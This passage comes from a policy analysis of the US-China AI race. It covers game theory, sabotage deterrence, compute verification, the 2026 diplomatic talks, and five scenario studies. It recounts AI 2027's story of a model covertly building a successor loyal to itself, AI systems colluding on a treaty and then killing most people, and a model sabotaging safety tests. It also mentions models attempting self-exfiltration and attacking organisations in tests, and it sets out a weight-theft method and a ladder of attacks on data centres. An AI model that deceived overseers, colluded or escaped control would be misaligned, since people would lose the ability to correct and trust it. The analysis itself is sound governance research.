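A small example, with invented payoffs rather than Root's, shows why a shared danger can have this effect. The table gives one country's payoff, where *r* is the expected harm to each country if at least one of them races.

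| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 − *r* |
| Race | 4 − *r* | 1 − *r* |

If *r* is zero, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Once *r* is above 1, a country that races alone does worse than if both hold back, so neither has a reason to break an agreement that the other keeps. But if one country races, the danger is already there, and the other still does better by racing too.

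Game theorists call this second situation a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that both would rather hunt the stag, but only if the other does too. In the example, a country should hold back if the probability *p* that its rival will do the same is high enough:

*p* > 1/*r*

A country has to be more than 80% sure of its rival if *r* is 1.25, but only 25% sure if *r* is 4. So the greater the shared danger, the less trust an agreement needs.

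This depends on where leaders think the danger comes from. The example assumes that one racing country is enough to create all of it. If each racing country added its own *r* instead, any *r* above 1 would make holding back the better choice, whatever the rival did. A government that believes its rival will cause a catastrophe anyway has the weakest reason to stop.

Decision-makers must also see the danger as large, and rivalry can change how they see it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in a race for AI might tolerate a more than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind. Companies can behave similarly. In the model in *The AGI Race and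 Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a market above a critical size race for AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Root's first game ends in sabotage that leaves both countries worse off. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage alone could keep both safe. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that rushes to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has less reason to begin.

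Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. Physical attacks on the same targets
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

They argue that defence is much harder than attack. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers might still get in.

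States would have to manage the threat carefully by making clear which actions they regard as more serious than others, building data centres far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them. The last measure has a precedent in the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. A state under threat would also have a reason to let inspectors in, because they could confirm that a data centre only runs services for ordinary customers.

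Critics doubt that the threat is credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into steps, two of which are that China would attack to avoid losing its power and that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. If China would not attack, there is no deterrence, and if the United States would not back down, the policy could start the war it was meant to prevent.

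Progress in AI is also hard to observe because the important advances are in code, data and private computing clusters, which satellites can't count the way they count missile silos. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, would let a rival spy on most companies' projects. Such spying may reveal what researchers are discussing, but the rival still has to judge whether their next model will be slightly better or decisive.

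That judgement is harder because AI development has no unmistakable event, like a nuclear launch, to watch for. AI improves step by step, and a model that completes two-week tasks looks much like one that completes one-week tasks. Even "automating AI research" is a matter of degree, since AI could do 30%, 60% or 90% of it. If rivals put the threshold in different places, one may think it is safely below the line when the other decides to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining thresholds among the "wicked" problems that have no fixed solution.

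Covert sabotage is also hard to recognize, because training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes. This helps an attacker avoid detection, but a developer that mistakes sabotage for bad luck learns nothing about the danger of continuing. A developer could also blame sabotage for an ordinary failure and may then retaliate against an innocent rival.

Even if the threat works, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects it to slow AI down but not stop it permanently. The paper also argues that good security conflicts with deterrence. If developers became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The strict security RAND recommends for model weights would rule out many of the milder forms of attack, because isolated networks and close supervision of staff hinder saboteurs as well as thieves.

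### Would a faster race be safer?

In her essay in the collection on the AGI race, Sarah Kreps draws a different conclusion from the difficulty of observing progress. She starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. When a state arms itself for defence, its rivals may be unable to tell why, so they assume the worst and arm too. Such uncertainty contributed to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

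Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows how far anyone else has got. Passing through it quickly would leave less time for mistakes, provided that governments and companies could see one another's progress. Sharing test results, the size of training runs and the use of computing power would be enough, without publishing code or admitting inspectors. AGI itself might then make crises less dangerous, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade.

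In the same collection, Miles Brundage sees speed as the problem. Companies once held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers only a few days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if other companies did. Brundage argues that faster competition leads to more corner-cutting, which has worse consequences as AI becomes more capable.

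Kreps's argument requires both speed and openness, but a race tends to produce speed at the expense of openness. Kreps accepts that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress while its rival hides. In 2026 the US government kept even its framework for reviewing new models secret, and developers can keep their best models in-house.

Faster progress adds to the uncertainty if it stays hidden. If a government learns six months late what its rival's models can do, the lag formula implies that those models can now handle tasks 3.2 times as long as the government knows about, compared with 1.8 times when the doubling time was seven months. However, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, close rivals cut more corners on safety when they can see each other's capabilities.

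Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which left decades of uncertainty that faster development could shorten. If companies come to prefer AI systems to humans as researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect, much of that uncertain period may already be over. Faster development would then shorten it only a little, and governments would lose time they need to agree on what to disclose.

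### What inspectors could check

When rivals want an agreement, each has to be confident enough that the other will keep it. In the stag hunt example, verification raises *p*, the probability that the rival is holding back.

Limits on computing power are the easiest to check, because training a frontier model takes large buildings, a lot of electricity and specialised chips. Belfield notes that the supply chain for these chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials. The nuclear goods that states control each have between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A registry could give every advanced chip a unique number and record each sale. Inspectors could then visit randomly chosen data centres to confirm that the chips are there and that nobody has tampered with them.

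At a registered data centre, an auditor could use the random challenges that Belfield describes to find chips busy with undeclared work. If a developer secretly uses 1% of its chips, about 300 challenges give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The auditor also needs honest usage reports, since a busy chip might be doing permitted work. The registry has to be reliable because the auditor can't challenge chips in a data centre that nobody has declared.

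| What an agreement might limit | How to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who has advanced chips | Registry, records of each sale, random visits | Smuggled chips and those sold before the registry existed |
| The size of training runs | Usage reports, random challenges, inspections | Runs divided among many sites, and better methods that need less computing power |
| Secret data centres | Satellite images, electricity use | Sites that look like ordinary data centres |
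| The kind of AI that a developer is building | Inspectors with access to code and commands | Commercial and military secrets |
| Human approval of military decisions | No established method | The same software can run with or without approval |

A fixed limit on computing power also becomes weaker over time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, then after two years a permitted training run will achieve what once took a run eight times larger. An agreement meant to keep AI below a dangerous level would have to keep lowering the limit. Belfield wants the threshold for extra scrutiny to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest systems. A rising threshold suits a regulator with limited staff, but it would not cap capability.

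Inspectors would have to look much more closely to check what a developer is building. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection on the AGI race, argue that traditional arms control fits AI badly because civilian and military systems are often functionally identical. Inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from profitable markets. The cartel would make it easier to see what a rival is deploying but would not limit how capable the AI is.

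Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI as the inspector, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. A system inside the data centre would read the code and commands, then report only whether the developer is keeping to the agreement. The parties could design it to reveal nothing else, whereas a human inspector would remember any trade secrets they saw. Both sides would first have to trust the system, and in 2026 developers still could not fully explain or predict the behaviour of their own models.

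Checks also need consequences for countries that fail them. In Belfield's proposal, countries that don't regulate frontier AI to an agreed standard could not import advanced chips. This would give a country that can't make equally good chips itself a reason to join, even if it does not much fear AI. Belfield wrote in 2024 that such institutions may take years or decades to build, but that governments had already taken the first steps.

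### Talks and commitments in 2026

The events of 2026 provide a rough test of both mechanisms, because AI became much more capable that year and its dangers became more visible. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests. Public incidents like these can do more for cooperation than a private warning, because each government knows that the other has seen them.

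By early September, the United States and China were preparing talks on AI safety. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that these would be their first official talks solely about AI since President Trump returned to office. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents.

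The announcements gave few details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts side by side, and the Chinese text still calls it AI.

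The two countries were getting on better in general, so fear of AI may not be the main reason for these steps. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the same summit extended a trade truce by two months, continued work on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods and led to a planned memorandum on military crisis communications. Even so, a government that saw AI only as a prize would have had little reason to set up a channel about accidents.

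Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

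The most specific result came out a day later in a television interview. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer examines each target, or that someone approved the whole system months earlier.

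There are signs that Chinese officials take the danger seriously. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit China to anything, but because the journal's main readers are party officials, it is better evidence of what the party wants its own people to think than a speech to foreign diplomats would be.

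Britain wants to bring in more countries. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes China and the United States, so Britain will have to persuade a US president who has just rejected global rules.

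| Step | Status in early December 2026 | What it obliges states to do |
|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | Announced by both governments | Meet and exchange views |
| Channel for AI incidents | Announced by both governments | Set up the channel, with no published rules on what to report |
| Minimum guardrails | Agreed in general terms | Nothing specific that either side has published |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Described by Bessent | Nothing in writing |
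| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain for 2027 | Nothing yet |
| US controls on chip exports | In force | Exporters must obey US law, but China has agreed to nothing |

Only the last of these is binding, and it is part of the competition. None of the others limits what a developer may train or gives anyone a right to inspect. Still, a working channel might keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and regular talks could let each side learn how much the other fears a loss of control. But a high score on the British scale for global cooperation requires shared governance standards, and the two leading AI powers had not agreed on any.

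BigGo Finance also reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. A government can sensibly restrict exports while negotiating, because talks have few drawbacks and a larger lead is useful if they fail. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead also makes the leader more careful. But export controls may make the rival more hostile. If the controls doubled the American lead from one month to two and also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level in the model would stay at 0.2 and the risk of disaster at 80%.

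## How five published studies combine the links

Access, security and cooperation depend on one another as well as on capability. If China steals a model's weights, for example, the United States may become more hostile and less willing to let inspectors into its data centres. Five studies published between April 2025 and August 2026 examine these interactions. Two, from the AI Futures Project, each tell one main story year by year. The other three, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, compare several possible futures. Each outcome depends heavily on one or two steps, so a reader who doubts those steps has reason to doubt the outcome.

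### AI 2027: secrecy, theft and a two-month lead

In AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months. OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research, so each generation helps build the next.

| Model | When OpenBrain has it | Speed of progress in methods, compared with people alone | Who can use it |
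|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5 times, later 2 | The public, from early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | A small group of staff and officials |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, rising to 10 by June | OpenBrain, while the public gets a weaker version in July |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 times | OpenBrain |

In the scenario, better methods account for about half of AI progress, and more computing power accounts for the rest. OpenBrain works on methods at 50 times human speed, so it completes about a year's worth of that work every week.

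At first, competition pushes OpenBrain to sell its best model, Agent-1, because several public models, including an open-weight one, have caught up with its predecessor. The company keeps Agent-2 in-house because it might be able to copy itself to outside servers and survive there, and because the company wants to concentrate on its own research. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't see Agent-2 either. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the institute before deployment, but it counts only a release to outsiders as deployment. The public learns of Agent-4 through a leak in October 2027, when the model is already doing most of the company's research.

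In mid-2026, China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese government therefore starts merging the country's AI research into one collective and prepares to steal OpenBrain's weights. It may get only one chance, since OpenBrain will improve its security after a theft, so it must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

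In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain's security has reached SL3 on RAND's scale, a level not meant to stop states. With help from someone who has administrator access, the thieves copy 4% of the model's 2.5-terabyte file from each of 25 servers. Each piece leaves in under five minutes, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in the data centre's traffic, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. OpenBrain then restricts its outgoing connections so tightly that a similar theft of Agent-3 would take more than three months.

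By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. China has cut its lag by two thirds since mid-2026, but it has fallen further behind in theHUMAN work that the lag represents, because research is now much faster. In mid-2026, when work on methods ran at 1.5 times the human speed, a six-month lag equalled nine months of such work by people alone. In the summer of 2027, when the speed-up is between 10 and 25 times, a two-month lag equals 20 to 50 months.

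China runs the stolen model but progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips. The theft matters most for its effect on American decisions, because it helps keep China close enough that any pause looks dangerous. *Introducing AI 2027*, a short account by one of the scenario's authors, describes an arms race that leads both countries to cut corners on safety.

The story divides in October, when a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Safety researchers have found signs that the model is working against the company, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one version and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

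If the committee carries on, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve its own goals instead of OpenBrain's. Fearing China, the US government then uses the successor throughout the armed forces and has it direct the build-up of a robot economy. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace treaty that actually serves their own interests. The AI they design to enforce it kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

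If the committee slows down, OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4 and trains a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, so the president forces five American competitors to sell it most of their computing power, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain has an aligned model by January 2028, and most people soon become rich. But the committee controls the superintelligence, so their future depends on how a few executives and officials use it.

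Both endings follow from the same models, theft and rivalry, and the difference between extinction and prosperity is whether two committee members change sides. Slowing down also helps only because alignment research succeeds within about three months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, considers that far too short and expected it to take probably more than a year, according to a summary of his 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The AI Futures Project wrote the slowdown ending to show what seemed most likely to leave people in control from the same bad starting position, and never recommended it.

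### Plan A: open research and closed weights

The AI Futures Project published its actual recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group doesn't predict this outcome but considers it plausible enough to aim for. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes the United States makes only good choices. Other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

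The plan has six main steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The authors expect them to find 98.5%.
3. They pause the training of new models, move the chips into licensed data centres and let each other's auditors in. The monitoring equipment needs another one or two years of development.
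4. Training speeds up again in the early 2030s under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it under heavy guard to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, if they are confident that the AI is aligned, they give it final control over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

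Plan A breaks the link between capability and restricted access by making companies publish their research. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Other companies and countries can then use the leaders' methods to catch up, and people everywhere can use the resulting models as a service. The weights stay closed because, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, terrorists could use an open model without its safeguards to design a biological weapon, and a secret project could use one to start automating its own research. Without the deal, the authors expect AI to go from dominating top human experts to superintelligence in two months.

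This world would be hard to place on the British access scale. Its many frontier developers and wide public use suggest a 5, but its open-weight models are well behind the closed ones, which suggests a 1.

Slower progress breaks the link between capability and poor security. Under the shared ceiling, developers can wait for safeguards without losing to a rival. The pause in the mid-2030s also comes before AI becomes too capable for guards to contain. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor every action a model takes, and the data centres' connections are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. Spies also have less to steal because the methods are already public.

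Cooperation is possible in the story because both governments fear losing control of AI and China also fears losing the race. A deal that lets Chinese companies catch up is better for China than falling further behind. Each country can see what the other's chips are doing, so they don't have to trust each other. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that later equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

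The whole plan depends on this bargain, which may be its weakest part. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China are the ones Washington is most likely to reject: access to American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Inspectors who check compliance can't settle this disagreement over who should be ahead.

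The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Together, these estimates imply about a 4–17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids total catastrophe. The plan is still useful as a scenario because it describes a future missing from the British set of 2026, in which AI beats experts and is widely available under common rules.

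### Four courses and a case for stopping

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, would stop much earlier. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates the risk of four kinds of disaster under each.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
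| Build an "off switch", then halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means that a bad state of affairs, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent. The ratings are the authors' own judgements.

Light regulation resembles the present, where private companies compete with little government control. Barnett and Scher don't expect it to last, because governments will get more involved once AI matters for their economies and armies. They also expect developers to release very capable open models. They think some technologies, such as biological weapons, are much easier to attack with than to defend against, so defences may not keep up with the threats from these models as some people hope they will.

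A national project would bring development under the US government, which would race to gain control over AI worldwide. Fewer people would have dangerous models, so the risk of misuse would fall. The project would still have to do seven things: keep its lead, keep AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab at home. Barnett and Scher don't give odds for these, but if each had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of achieving all seven would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A plan can therefore be more likely to fail than succeed even if every part of it looks likely to work.

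The threat of sabotage, much like the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would slow AI development without a treaty. For this to work, developers must be able to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but rival states must still be able to observe the projects and damage them. Security would therefore have to stop at about SL3 on RAND's scale.

Barnett and Scher accept only the off switch and halt. Governments would first build the legal and technical means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, starting with the specialised chips. They could do this before agreeing that a halt is necessary, and people who don't fear misaligned AI might still want these controls as protection against terrorism. Once there was enough political will, states would stop frontier development until researchers had good reason to think they could resume safely.

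The authors admit that a halt would be difficult to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. The necessary research might take decades, and a halt still carries a medium risk of lock-in. They prefer it because they expect superintelligence built in the near future to cause human extinction by default. Someone who thought alignment was likely to succeed on time would have much less reason to accept decades without better medicines or faster growth.

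A later draft agreement from the institute adds some details. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of computing operations in a training run and restrict research that could make AI dangerously capable. Inspectors would track chips and check how they are used. People could keep using current AI that is safe while frontier development is halted.

### Who gains power from AGI

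AI 2027 and the MIRI agenda treat the gap between the United States and China as vital. RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, consider more broadly how AGI would affect the balance of power.

RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) presents eight scenarios that differ in how centralised AGI development is and who gains power from it. They include renewed rivalry between two blocs (Cold War 2), American dominance like that after the Soviet collapse (The New '90s) and a world without AGI (The Corked Bottle). RAND chose developments that could change the world order, including unlikely ones, so the number of scenarios with a given outcome does not indicate how probable that outcome is.

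The two dimensions help separate questions that AI 2027 combines. AI 2027 has few leading developers, one of them American, so concentration and American power rise together. But a single project could equally belong to China or to a group of allies. Development could also spread to many companies while one country still gained the most, perhaps because it had the best factories or armed forces. A scenario therefore has to explain both how many developers there are and what their governments can do with the results.

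CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers that second question in detail and argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. Some attempts to turn AGI into power could fail. For instance, a brilliant weapon design is of little use to a country that can't manufacture the weapon in time.

CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could shift power between the two countries: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military abilities, misaligned or uncontrolled AI, and political upheaval. The first three encourage a race, while uncontrolled AI endangers both countries and so favours cooperation. Political upheaval could encourage either, since a government facing mass unemployment may want to slow AI development or blame a foreign enemy.

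CNAS also divides the competition into four phases. At first both states are pursuing AGI, then one is about to get it, then only one has it, and finally both do. In AI 2027, the phase in which only one side has AGI is very short because China is two months behind. Plan A tries to skip that phase by raising the ceiling for both countries at once, while MIRI's halt would keep both in the first phase for decades. In practice, the two governments may not know which phase they are in.

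The result is a mixture of rivalry and cooperation that governments have to manage because they cannot end it. CNAS wants Washington to set up channels for AI talks with China and to keep American technology from helping Chinese developers. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, and running an exercise on how the United States might stop China from building it. Each measure makes sense if the others fail. But if China learned about the last two, it would have good reason to hide its most advanced projects, and the talks would become less informative.

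### The five studies side by side

| Study | Who has the best model | Who can use it | Protection of weights | Cooperation | Step that carries the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | OpenBrain, with China close behind | OpenBrain and some officials, with weaker versions for the public | Too weak to stop China at first, much stronger later | None until AI systems arrange it | The vote on Agent-4 |
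| *Plan A* | Several companies in several countries | People everywhere, as a service | Very strong, but methods are public | Shared ceiling and mutual inspection | The bargain between the US and China |
| MIRI's halt | Nobody may go past a common limit | Users keep current AI that is safe | One of several tools for enforcing the halt | Global restrictions on chips, training and research | Enough political will, for long enough |
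| RAND | One project or many, depending on the scenario | Depends on the scenario | Not one of the two main dimensions | From rivalry to alliances | How centralised development is |
| CNAS | Either country, both or neither | Depends on how each country applies AGI | The US should guard its own technology and prepare to take China's | Limited talks alongside rivalry | Turning AGI into power |

*AI 2027* is the only one of the five studies in which high capability, narrow access, weak security and hostility occur together for most of the story, as they do in the British Take-Off. In *Plan A*, AI is far more capable than today's, but access is wide and the two main rivals cooperate. This outcome results from changes to what developers and governments are allowed to do, which suggests that the links in Annex B describe what happens if nobody intervenes.

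### When the links form loops

If several links hold at once, an effect can strengthen its own cause. In AI 2027, theft helps keep China close, the close race makes OpenBrain less willing to pause, and faster progress makes its next model more worth stealing.

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much the first part of this loop could matter. Suppose complete safety takes ten months and enmity is 0.5. A leader six months ahead can take every precaution. If a theft cuts its lead to two months, or 0.2 of the time complete safety takes, its safety level falls to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 60%.

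Such a loop doesn't have to run out of control. Suppose that losing one month of lead makes the leader behave in ways that cost it another *k* months, perhaps by provoking more spying, and that this loss has the same effect again. The total loss is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) months, if *k* is less than 1

One lost month becomes two if *k* is 0.5 and ten if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the losses keep growing until something else stops them. Readers cannot learn the true value of *k* from a story, because its author decides how strongly each side reacts. In AI 2027, the theft loop runs only once, since OpenBrain responds by making another theft much slower.

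Secrecy can block verification in a similar way. Rivals hide their work because they fear theft and sabotage, so neither can show that it is developing AI safely, and both have more reason to race and to hide. In AI 2027, American diplomats tell China in the summer of 2028 that its leading model is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. China suspects a trick, refuses, and runs American tests on its own computers instead. The model passes, but it may have sabotaged the tests, because it already helps to run the data centres' security.

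*Plan A* tries to reverse this loop. Open research shows each side what the other is doing, which reduces fear and makes inspections easier to accept. But openness also helps cheats. If China hides 1.5% of its chips, *AI 2027*'s rule of thumb that research slows in proportion to computing power implies that the hidden project would need 67 years to do a year of full-speed work. *Plan A* estimates that such a project could become decisive in only somewhat more than a decade. One likely reason is that the hidden project can learn from everyone else's published methods.

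To limit this leak, *Plan A* relies more on adding chips than on improving methods, since a secret project can copy a published idea but not a data centre. But Kokotajlo expects that if the deal broke down, the two countries might resume their race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the extra chips to fuel waiting for a spark. If extinction was 99% likely without the deal, a faster race could add little to the risk. But if the risk was 10%, because a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow, *Plan A* could greatly increase it.

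Under the proposed "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", China puts its new data centres in Canada and America puts its own in Mongolia, each within reach of the other country's army. If the deal collapses, the Americans and Canadians will move to seize the Chinese centres, and China will destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, the roles are reversed. Both sides should then end up with about as much computing power as they had before the deal.

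This protection has to work in a crisis, when people are prone to mistakes. If one side believed the other was about to attack its data centres, it might want to act first. Open research also brings the two countries almost level, and in the race model the leader has the strongest reason to drop precautions when a rival is close behind. *Plan A* is therefore safest while the ceiling holds, but could be more dangerous than the original race if the ceiling fails and the chips survive.

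### Disagreements about the same steps

In *Plan A*, publishing research improves safety because outsiders can check a company's work and rivals can see that nobody is cheating. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict some of the same research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement explained the worry behind such restrictions. If someone published a much more efficient way to build AI, people might train a dangerous system on modest hardware, and inspecting large data centres would no longer help. The commenter would let only people with a security clearance work on advanced methods.

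One reply was that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another was that the American and Chinese governments would both know about the new method, so each could use it in secret. The disagreement partly depends on whether the next big advance will come from a clever idea or from more computing power. If the advance needs huge data centres, openness is fairly safe, because inspectors can still find the people using it.

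A weaker kind of openness might be easier to achieve. *Total research transparency would be nice*, whose author works at METR, describes efforts to develop outside auditing of AI companies. This could protect more trade secrets, but other researchers and the public would be less able to check for themselves whether they can trust the AI systems.

The studies also disagree about how long a halt could last. MIRI thinks researchers may need decades, but *Plan A* doubts that a halt would last that long. The START agreements on nuclear weapons held for about 30 years, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left. A longer halt would also give hidden projects more time to catch up, and better chips and methods would eventually let smaller groups train dangerous AI. *Plan A* therefore uses the time to build more capable AI that can help with safety research.

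The AI Futures Project still takes a longer pause seriously and includes it as an alternative called Plan S. It would prefer this plan if the deal looked stable and if building more capable AI early on did little for safety. Those are factual questions, so the AI Futures Project and MIRI could agree on a plan if they agreed on the answers. At present, MIRI is more worried about the next models, while the AI Futures Project is more worried that a treaty will collapse.

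A technological lead has a different role in each study. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain needs a lead to have time for safety work, so the president concentrates computing power in that one company. *Plan A* deliberately lets the lead shrink, because a lead makes others afraid and gives its owners too much power. CNAS wants to keep American technology from helping China even while the two countries talk. All three positions are consistent with the theory, because a larger lead gives more time for precautions when there is no agreement, but the country that is behind may refuse to accept a permanent disadvantage under an agreement.

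The studies differ over whether China is in a race for AGI. In AI 2027, China's leader commits the whole country in mid-2026 to catching up. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Kokotajlo now suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow their Chinese competitors. If that is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without losing as much of its lead as the committee in AI 2027 feared.

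## How far the scenarios can be trusted

Scenario writers have to assume either that China is racing towards AGI or that it isn't, before anyone knows which is true. Readers who think the assumption is wrong can change it. Faults in the method are harder to correct because they affect every scenario it produces.

### One score for uneven abilities

Most frameworks give AI a single capability score or level, which wrongly implies that a system's abilities all improve together. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took over AISI's hardest test network but scored below chance when judging AI safety proposals.

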